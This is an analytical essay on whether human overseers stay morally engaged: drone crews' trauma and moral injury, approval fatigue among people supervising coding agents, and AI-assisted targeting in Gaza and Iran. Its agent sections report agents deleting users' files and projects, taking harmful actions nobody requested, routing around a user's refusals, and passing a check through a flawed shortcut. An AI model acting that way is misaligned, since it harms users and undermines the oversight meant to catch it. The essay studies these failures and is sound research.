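Operators have reasons to keep quiet about mental health problems. Yackley said that the antidepressants doctors commonly prescribe for depression, anxiety or PTSD put an operator on non-flying status, so operators who ask for help can lose their jobs. An anonymous survey should reduce that fear, which is one reason its figures may be higher than those from medical records. Some fear may remain, because commanders sent the invitation to Chappelle's survey, and Gal and colleagues suspect that some Israeli operators worried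 about being identified because so few people do the job.

*A Playstation Mentality to Killing* (Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, 2025) examines stigma directly. It is based on interviews with 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel who knew the work of drone pilots, including scholars, a therapist and military personnel. They said that drone pilots develop mental health problems because of their work, and that the military is more likely to stigmatize these problems because the pilots are far from the battlefield. They also described differences between countries and units. Eleven chosen interviewees can't show how common the problems are, but their accounts can help explain why a survey or a clinic might miss them.

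People who don't answer can also skew a survey's results. About 1,140 crew members did not complete Chappelle's survey. If 5% of them had high PTSD scores, the true rate would be 3.3%, twice the published one. Results also depend on which jobs a survey covers. Norrholm and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Bufford and colleagues that sorted crew members into a distressed group and a healthy one. The distressed group had more imagery analysts and more pilots who carried out strikes, so a survey of pilots alone would miss some of the people most affected.

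### Trauma and guilt

These PTSD figures don't measure conscience, because PTSD begins with exposure to death or injury and a person can develop it without having decided anything. Norrholm and colleagues describe "Jane", who spent six years in a drone safety unit and repeatedly watched recordings of collisions and unintended casualties to find out what had gone wrong. She had not fired anything, but she began to have nightmares in which she was present at the events. When a clinician told her that she had significant symptoms of PTSD, she replied that she couldn't have it because she "just watched videos".

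Moral injury depends on what a person believes about right and wrong. "Jamie", an intelligence coordinator whom Lee interviewed, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and then joined the Reaper force to protect troops. His first strike destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives and also killed several civilians. The crew had followed the rules and acted on the best intelligence they had. They then watched for hours as people took the bodies out of the wreck. Jamie told Lee he would never forget it and would never want to. Lee offers this as a possible case of moral injury, not a diagnosis.

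The same person can have both PTSD and moral injury. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, made his PTSD diagnosis public in 2013. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* recounts that when an interviewer asked him about PTSD that year, he answered that "my deal is more moral injury". The paper warns that a PTSD diagnosis can hide the moral problem behind a medical one. Researchers who rely on medical records are especially likely to miss the moral problem. According to SOAA, American psychiatrists added moral injury to their diagnostic manual only last year, as a problem that may need attention, not a mental disorder.

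A few studies have measured moral injury itself. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, summarizes one by Ogle, Reichwald and Rutland (2018) on US Air Force intelligence personnel. Analysts who had seen more graphic events reported more symptoms of both moral injury and traumatic stress.

The most detailed analysis so far, by the Air Force's own psychologists, is *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026). It presents data from about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. Respondents reported how often they had encountered 16 kinds of combat event through a screen, how much support they got from colleagues and leaders, and how far they had experienced moral violations or betrayal. The events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support was. Events that involved noncombatants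 or a feeling of responsibility had the strongest links.

We would expect this if moral injury comes from taking responsibility for people's lives, but the link partly results from what the questionnaire measures. The researchers used the Moral Injury Events Scale, on which people report whether they have seen, done or suffered things that violate their values. Someone who has watched civilians die will report more such events, whether or not she has lasting guilt. A high score shows that she recognized a wrong, which is a sign of moral engagement, but it is weaker evidence of injury.

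Colon Rivera and colleagues also warn that the people with the worst experiences may leave. If they do, a squadron's average moral injury could fall even though nobody in it felt better.

### Close by camera

Lee's "distance paradox" is that drone crews are farther from their targets than any earlier air crews were, yet see them better than most of them did. At full zoom, he says, the view is not much different from the view at about 100 yards, the distance between fighter planes in the First World War. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and could see a city burning but not the people in it. Physical distance need not create moral distance if the camera is good and the crew watches long enough.

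Coeckelbergh based his idea that watching targets for a long time restores empathy on press interviews. Lee's interviews give it much stronger support, though they also show wide differences between people. Most crew members felt some empathy for their targets and could still do the job. One very experienced man said that he felt "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely moved. Two others had each become unable to kill anyone, even an identified enemy fighter they were legally permitted to strike.

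Those two were clearly able to refuse, and they still saw a person through the camera. But a crew member who can't carry out any strike isn't distinguishing the wrongful ones from the rest. Their refusals are strong evidence that they felt something about the strikes, but weak evidence that they scrutinized them. The man who felt cold may have judged targets better, or he may have stopped judging them. Lee could not tell whether he had always been like that or had become so through experience.

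Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House, a counselor to drone crews, tried to explain why some strikes trouble crews more than others. They call the attachment a crew forms to a target "cognitive combat intimacy" and think it grows with the sharpness of the picture and the time spent watching. A sniper has much more of it than an artillery gunner who fires at a map square. For certain targets, the better the crews knew the target, the less the strike troubled them. This surprised Blair and House, who had expected more intimacy to mean more trauma.

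Blair and House attribute this to crews coming to agree with the order. They think the risk of moral injury is highest when a crew sees a man clearly but knows nothing about him, because the crew feels that it is killing a person for no reason. If the crew then learns that he has murdered hostages and is likely to kill again, the strike starts to seem necessary. When the enemy is more sympathetic, such as a conscript, Blair and House expect each further detail to make the killing harder. They drew these curves from their experience with the crews and did not measure them.

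Agreement of this kind could come from good moral reasoning. Blair and House say that crews debated their targets at length during quiet hours, and that Blair once got into a shouting match over whether a strike was justified. It could also come from a persuasive briefing. A crew can see that a man buys food and hugs his children, but it mostly depends on others to know what he has done. Lee quotes the First World War pilot James McCudden, who shot down a German crew and wrote that they "deserved to die" because they must have been lazy in training. Believing this seems to have helped him, though he had no way of knowing whether it was true.

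We can tell whether a crew used its own judgment or was simply persuaded only if we know whether it would have objected to a weak case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same counterfactual test to control. A crew that agrees with every target after every briefing provides no check on targeting, even though its members have a clear conscience.

### Three people to one aircraft

A three-person crew on an eight-hour shift gives one aircraft 24 person-hours of attention. Someone who oversees twelve aircraft for the same eight hours can give each 40 minutes, one thirty-sixth as much. If crews come to see people as real by watching them for a long time, she has much less chance to do so before anyone asks her to approve a strike.

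The crews' guilt and refusals therefore show that people can stay morally engaged through a camera when they outnumber their machines, but not that one person with many machines would feel the same. Blair and House expect the lessons of the Reaper crews to apply to fighter pilots who command several uncrewed "wingmen", and to anyone who directs killing through technology. Their advice about rest and counseling may well apply, but their account of intimacy may not, since it depends on watching for long periods.

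A Reaper crew can share responsibility with many other people. Commanders authorize the strike, and the squadron's operations room, an air operations center in Qatar and several intelligence agencies may all be watching the same video. Diffusion of responsibility should be strong in such a group, yet many crew members plainly feel responsible. This may be partly because other people see their work. The squadrons customarily show a recording of each strike at a morning briefing, and Cymek's experiments suggest that people make more effort when they expect someone to look at their own work. Someone overseeing fifty drones alone might have no such audience.

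The campaign against ISIS is the closest these studies come to a case of divided attention. Blair and House describe crews who worked on several targets in different areas within a week and had trouble remembering who was who. Strikes came so quickly that some "could not remember all the people they killed". Squadrons reviewed whether the missile had hit at the right angle and then moved on to the next target, which left little time to consider what the killing meant. This fits the prediction that people feel less for each target when they divide their time among more of them. But the crews were also exhausted after years without a proper break. Blair and House blame the exhaustion, which they think is more likely than distance to turn killing into something like a video game.

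### What low moral injury could mean

If a survey of people who each oversee fifty armed drones found almost no moral injury, that alone would not show that the new system protects them. The system may protect them, for instance by hitting fewer civilians or by leaving them time to recover. But they may also never have seen anyone on the ground as a person, or have approved so many strikes that they no longer react. Blair and House's account allows for all of these explanations, because they expect little immediate moral injury in people who fire at abstractions, agree with the strike or have gone numb.

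High moral injury would be nearly as hard to interpret. Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, thinks AI could cause moral injury through "nominal responsibility without genuine control". On this view, an overseer might suffer because she had approved decisions she had no time to judge. Her guilt would show that she cared, but her approvals could still have been a formality. Kirkpatrick told Campbell (2026, *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*) that it is still an open question whether AI increases moral injury at all.

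To interpret a low score, researchers would first need a record of what each overseer's machines had done, from a source other than the overseer. Somebody whose drones have hurt no one has little to feel guilty about. Among overseers with similar records of harm, a few further measures could separate the explanations:

| What researchers could check | Engaged and at peace | Unaware of the people | Numbed by repetition |
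|---|---|---|---|
| Before approving, can she say who might be hurt? | Yes | No, or only as a number | Yes, if asked |
| Does she stop planted strikes that are clearly wrong? | Yes | Only if the screen states the problem | Less often as the months pass |
| How does she react if she later sees the aftermath? | With sorrow, but she can explain her decision | With shock, and perhaps delayed guilt | With little feeling |
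| How did she score when she started? | Low if she agreed with her early strikes | Low | Higher than now |

The planted strikes would have to take place in a simulator or stop before any real weapon was fired, and the overseer must not know which strikes were planted. Researchers should study reactions only to recordings the unit would review anyway, since Jane's case suggests that watching such footage can itself do harm. They would also have to follow people from their first weeks in the job and keep contacting those who leave. Otherwise a unit that loses its most troubled members would look the same as one that protects them.

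Even with all of this, researchers could not tell whether the number of machines was responsible. To find out, they would need to compare overseers who differ only in how many machines they oversee. An air force could make this comparison as it moves from one crew per aircraft to one person overseeing several, if it began measuring before the change.

### The study that Congress ordered

The US defense law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who operate drones in combat. Section 737 calls for an unclassified report within a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*. Army Times (2026) gives the deadline as December, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings by the start of the month.

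The study must estimate how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are, so it should at least count moral injury separately from trauma. It must also examine shift work, lost sleep, watching killings remotely, and "emotional disengagement and isolation". This last item is close to the question of whether crews stop caring, but the law treats it as a source of stress for the crew, not as a danger to the people they watch. The researchers will also study analysts and people who assess targets, and will compare drone personnel with the crews of conventional combat aircraft.

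DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) points out that operators may still be reluctant to admit problems that could affect their careers. The requirements these outlets list do not include recording how many aircraft each person handles. A drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that the study would mostly concern the counterterrorism campaigns after 2001, when pilots sat continents away from the people they watched. She thought it was unlikely to cover the small, short-range drones that soldiers fly in Ukraine.

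## Approval records from people who supervise software agents

Researchers mostly have to ask drone crews how engaged they are, but when programmers supervise software agents, the program can log whether they approve each request for permission. These logs cover far more decisions than any survey of drone crews, though they record only the answer. A quick yes can come from someone who understood the request at a glance or from someone who never read it.

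### What an approval prompt shows

When a programmer gives a coding agent a task, a language model chooses the steps and a program around the model carries them out on her computer. A session can run to hundreds of steps. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* how that program may pause before a step and ask her to approve it. The prompt shows the proposed command, and she can refuse it, allow it once, or allow it and stop the program from asking about similar commands.

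In one example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt shows a small script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches the file for the old and new words. The user has to pick out the one part that changes the file. He approves the script and tells Codex not to ask again about that editing command. The replacement is harmless, but he has also agreed to future edits he hasn't seen.

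Short commands can be even harder to judge. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine and shows only the script's name, so anyone who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. The overseer needs to know whose files will change and whether anyone has a copy, but she often can't find this out from the command.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic argued for replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check, and it took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click "approve" by reflex.

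The catch rate, which is the share of bad requests a reviewer refuses, is a better measure of reviewing than the approval rate. If ten of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses ten harmless requests and approves all ten bad ones also has a 99% approval rate, and someone who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. At 97%, the thirty refusals could include every bad request or none of them.

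Bad requests may well be that rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and presumably most of those were fine too.

Changes in the approval rate are equally hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, either because users became less careful or because the agents made fewer requests worth refusing.

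The 97% also excludes commands that no longer trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The people who find prompts most tiresome may therefore contribute few of the recorded approvals.

Users reject plans much more often than commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, so they are able to say no to an agent. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy. But like the approval rate for commands, the rejection rate for plans doesn't show how well users review, because a perfect reviewer would also reject 39% of plans if 39% were unsuitable.

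People may also reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent works. About 65% said they did so when the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People who reject plans are probably mostly trying to get the software they want.

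### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic also measured the catch rate in a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study was about, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

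Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could account for only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a folder disappeared. Some may have read the command and reasonably decided that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a product to justify and published the result as part of its case for the automated check. It did not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

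Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so there are two possibilities. One tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none, or all of them may read about one prompt in seven. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous requests to the same person. In the first case, the chance that she stops at least one is still about 14%, which is the chance that she is one of the people who read everything. In the second, it is 1 − (1 − 0.136)¹⁰, or about 77%. An employer would need to know which is true before deciding whether to look for better reviewers or change the job.

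The fall from 17% to 5% fits Bandura's idea that people stop thinking about a task once it becomes routine. But Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Even a real decline could mean that, late in a session, testers either stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or became more reluctant to refuse any command. To find out which, we would need to know how often they refused harmless commands, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

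Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands at the start, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands late in the session, when they refused 5% of dangerous ones, they were barely distinguishing between the two, and approval had become almost entirely a formality. If they refused only 0.5% of harmless commands by then, they were ten times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one. Their sensitivity would be the same as at the start (a d′ of about 0.9), and they would only be demanding stronger evidence before refusing, as people do when they search for rare targets.

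People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. This group blocked about 60% of those seven but only about 6% of the actions the tasks required, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two.

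Yan's task was easier than the testers' in several ways. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas the testers faced one dangerous command among many routine ones. All the decisions together took less than two and a half minutes on average, too short for much fatigue. The prompts also described in plain language what the assistant would do and what data, people or money it involved. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but the experiment is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention.

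Refusals also varied with what the action would do. Of the 34 people, 27 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. This suggests they gave some thought to consequences. However, a public announcement would mainly expose the user, so refusing it doesn't show concern for anyone else.

### Approval fatigue

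Approval fatigue is a decline in care as approval requests pile up. Salerno and colleagues studied it by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

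One interviewee worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and said, "After that, I stopped caring." Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the generated work. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

"Fatigue" here covers several reasons a reviewer might skim requests. A tired reviewer should recover after a rest, and a hurried one should read more when given more time. A reviewer who has learned from hundreds of safe requests that the next is almost certainly safe would still skim it when rested and unhurried. None of these causes requires caring less about people. The interviewee who stopped caring was talking about permission requests and may never have connected them with anyone who could be hurt.

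Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex then stopped sending requests but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals. An agent that finds a permitted way to reach the same goal may be doing its job, but a person who objected to the goal itself has not stopped the agent from pursuing it.

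If overseers weigh harm, they should read more carefully when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, however, about 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers were most careful with requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved these without close review.

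Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can reread code later, but she has to judge a command before it runs, and its effects, such as a leaked password, may never appear in the code.

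In the survey, 65 developers worked on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

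That doesn't mean knowing about harm makes people careless. Developers who handle more prompts may hear of more incidents and also get more tired of clicking. Those who build medical software may rely on later tests to catch mistakes, and approving a familiar command without a close look can be sensible. Still, of the approval records, this survey comes closest to testing whether possible harm to others makes an overseer more careful, and it found no sign of such an effect.

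Fear of blame does not seem to stop developers from approving code they don't understand either. Of the developers, 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some of them could have read more, but that would have used up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

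### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A person who stops approving individual actions may still be watching. Anthropic found in February that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

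Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach may be better, because someone who follows the direction of the work can notice a mistake that unfolds over several steps, even if each step would look harmless in a prompt. She also chooses when to pay attention, so she doesn't tire from answering questions about trivial commands. Oversight is a broad practice on this view, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue through later checks.

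The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has switched off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Suppose a beginner sees two prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. She refuses at least one in about 6% of turns and also interrupts in 5%, so she stops the agent in about 11% of turns. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts in 9% of turns would stop the agent slightly less often. The real number of prompts per turn may differ, but a fair comparison has to count both refusals and interruptions.

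The experienced group may also differ from the beginners in other ways, since people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. A fall in interventions is not necessarily bad. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People also interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm to someone was not among the five reasons Anthropic listed. The interruptions show that experienced users are paying attention to the work, but not that they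 are thinking about who it might affect.

Interrupting also works only if the person sees the problem before the damage is done. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a deletion takes much less. Someone running a dozen agents would have to be looking at the right one. Anthropic counted turns and sessions but not how many agents each user had running, so its figures can't show whether people with more agents interrupt each one less. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that when agents start other agents, "you can't really perceive" what those agents are doing.

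On Anthropic's public programming interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes checking each one less practical, and experienced users may take on more of them. The drop is still somewhat concerning, because a complex task also gives an agent more chances to do something unexpected.

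### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues studied failures rather than approvals, collecting 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described weaknesses or demonstrations of how harm could occur.

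One agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Another user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

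User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide (a few reports fell into both groups). Zhong and colleagues think people switch the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session.

These two groups fail in different ways. A user who turns off every prompt has given up the chance to refuse, though she may have considered the risk and accepted it. Someone who reads an uninformative prompt and approves it may have tried to do the job properly, but however hard she tried or however conscientious she was, she could not have known what the script would do without opening it.

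The reports show how approval can fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often people catch dangerous commands. People rarely file a report when they read a prompt, spot a dangerous command and refuse it, so the collection contains many failures and almost no successes. No one knows how many sessions ended without trouble, either. Some losses also go unnoticed. In about 10% of the reports where the timing was clear, the user discovered the harm only later, and in 8% the person affected never realized.

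### A correct answer from one fly

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can miss a mistake if the result looks right. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) spent time with a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers let the agent finish and then examine its results and the record of its work, rather than approving each step.

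In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

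Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, uses simple graphs to check whether the analysis matches how a fly walks. He knows, for instance, that its left and right legs should alternate.

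Passi and Singh think that companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation users need to decide when to use them. They warn that users who lack these risk becoming moral crumple zones.

The time needed for that observation rises quickly. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Reading the messages behind twelve such answers would take six hours, not counting the time needed to check whether they were true.

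The laboratory's researchers were experts, and their work was to find agents' mistakes. Most overseers have less expertise and less time set aside for finding mistakes, so the fieldwork shows what close scrutiny requires rather than what usually happens. It also comes from one laboratory and has no comparison group. The researchers cared about sound method, which is a professional duty, but a wrong figure for a fly would not have hurt anyone.

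### Lost files and the people behind them

Lost files are better evidence of how closely people pay attention than of how much they care about others. Zhong and colleagues studied agents that worked on the user's own computer, so the person who failed to check was often the one who lost the files. People had a selfish reason to read the approval prompts and still let the agents run unchecked. If they skip checks that protect their own documents, skipping checks that protect strangers doesn't by itself show that they don't care about strangers.

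Inattention still matters morally. A tester who didn't read the dangerous command can't have judged whether it was right, so the low catch rate is evidence that testers weren't morally scrutinizing individual prompts. We can't infer from it what a tester would have done if she had understood that the command would wipe out a hospital's records. She might have refused at once or assumed that the records were someone else's responsibility.

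*Looks Fine to Me* acknowledges that logs of her activity wouldn't settle the matter. Researchers could instead stop some testers just after an approval and ask what the command would have done and whom it would have harmed. Testers who couldn't answer either weren't paying attention or didn't understand what they had approved. If testers described the harm correctly, researchers would need to ask why they had approved the command anyway, and those reasons would reveal more about conscience than the approval did.

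Even the available records of serious harm leave out the people affected. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. On the ten-point scale used for grading, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. The published examples describe what happened to the data, but not whether the deleted rows were a shop's old orders or a clinic's next-day appointments.

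## Testimony and inquiries about approving targets in war

Companies that sell coding agents can count how often users click "approve". Armies presumably keep similar records of who approved which target and when, but the two that have used software to propose targets on the largest scale have not published theirs. Outsiders know about their approvals mainly from anonymous testimony about Israel's war in Gaza and from inquiries into strikes that killed civilians during the American campaign in Iran that began in February 2026.

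### Twenty seconds for each name

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The article appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, a publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and in its sister publication Local Call. It drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to UPI (2024), the *Guardian* put the number of people marked at 37,000.

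+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes how three Israeli army systems worked together. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender marked so that the army could bomb them at home, along with their families and often their neighbors. The third system, Habsora, marked buildings.

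An officer still had to approve each target. But early in the war the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, according to a passage of Abraham's article reprinted by Longreads (2024). It did not require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer, who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target just to make sure it was a man, said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

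This was not quite a ritual approval, because an officer who found a woman on the list would presumably have refused. But the officer checked only the target's sex. An officer who worked this way would have approved a man whether he was a commander, a junior fighter or a civilian whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter.

Checking for women also removes few of the errors. If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If one in five of them were women, refusing all the women would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 men listed by mistake, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

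The officers say they knew that one in ten of the names was an error, so someone who approved fifty in a shift could expect about five to be wrong. Psychologists usually explain careless checking by saying that people relax when a machine has been right for a long time and overlook things that seldom appear. These explanations don't fit well when errors are this common and the people checking know about them. Automation bias may have played a part, but somebody in the army also seems to have decided that this many errors were acceptable.

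The arithmetic suggests that a shortage of people did not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could complete 37,000 reviews in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty analysts could complete in just over two weeks. Even at an hour each, those fifty would need only about three months, and the war had lasted almost six months when Abraham's article appeared. These figures are rough because officers may not have reviewed everyone whom Lavender marked, and a name may need another look shortly before a strike.

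### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects much of this. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence from different sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. Its procedures also call for a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target. Commanders then judge whether that harm would be excessive.

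The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender does. They could both be true about the analyst's duty, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The IDF did not say in its statement how long analysts spend on a target or how often they reject one.

Both sides could also be right about whether the rules changed, because an army can drop a restriction on whom it targets without changing its view of the law. The IDF said its legal policy stayed the same throughout the war, and that under this policy any member of an organized armed group is a lawful target. Fortune (2024) reported that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

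### Six unnamed witnesses

The six officers had inside knowledge, and admitting to approving a death in 20 seconds reflects badly on an officer, which makes the admission more believable. But outsiders can't check how many targets each officer handled or whether their units were typical. The *Guardian*'s article used the same sources, as The Conversation points out, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long they usually took. When +972 Magazine wrote about the subject again later that month, it attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in general, which makes one person's recollection sound like an average.

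The officers also had reasons to emphasize the machine. One told the *Guardian* that the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. This may accurately describe a moral buffer, or it may be an excuse the officer arrived at afterwards, since people who have helped to kill families may find it more bearable to think that a computer did it. Officers who were untroubled by the work had little reason to talk to a journalist, so the six may have been more troubled than their colleagues.

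*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The testimony is good evidence that some officers approved targets this way, but not of how many did. A log with the time of each approval and the number of refusals would settle most of the dispute, though the officers' own words would still be the only evidence of what they felt.

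### How policy and machine worked together in Gaza

If the officers are right, the army's policy did the most to remove scrutiny. According to +972 Magazine, officials loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilians the army was willing to kill in each strike, in some cases to hundreds for one senior target. If a reviewer's superiors have already decided that bombing a junior man's house and killing his neighbors are acceptable, she can no longer object on either ground. Lavender did not set those limits, and Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that how the army used such systems came down to "human decisions".

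But that policy would have been hard to carry out without the machine. The magazine reports that the systems produced more targets in a day than people could in a year. If analysts had needed to find each junior fighter by hand, the army would have had far fewer names to approve. The hurried approvals also depended on the permission to strike junior fighters, because under the old restriction to senior operatives the army could not have used most of Lavender's list.

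Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst can't discover that a tool's data is faulty by studying its output for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds. She would need to check the underlying intelligence, and the officers say the army did not require this.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. More than 1,000 targets were attacked within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command program made by the software company Palantir.

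The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven. The program combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single battlefield picture. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to strike it, including which munitions to use. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

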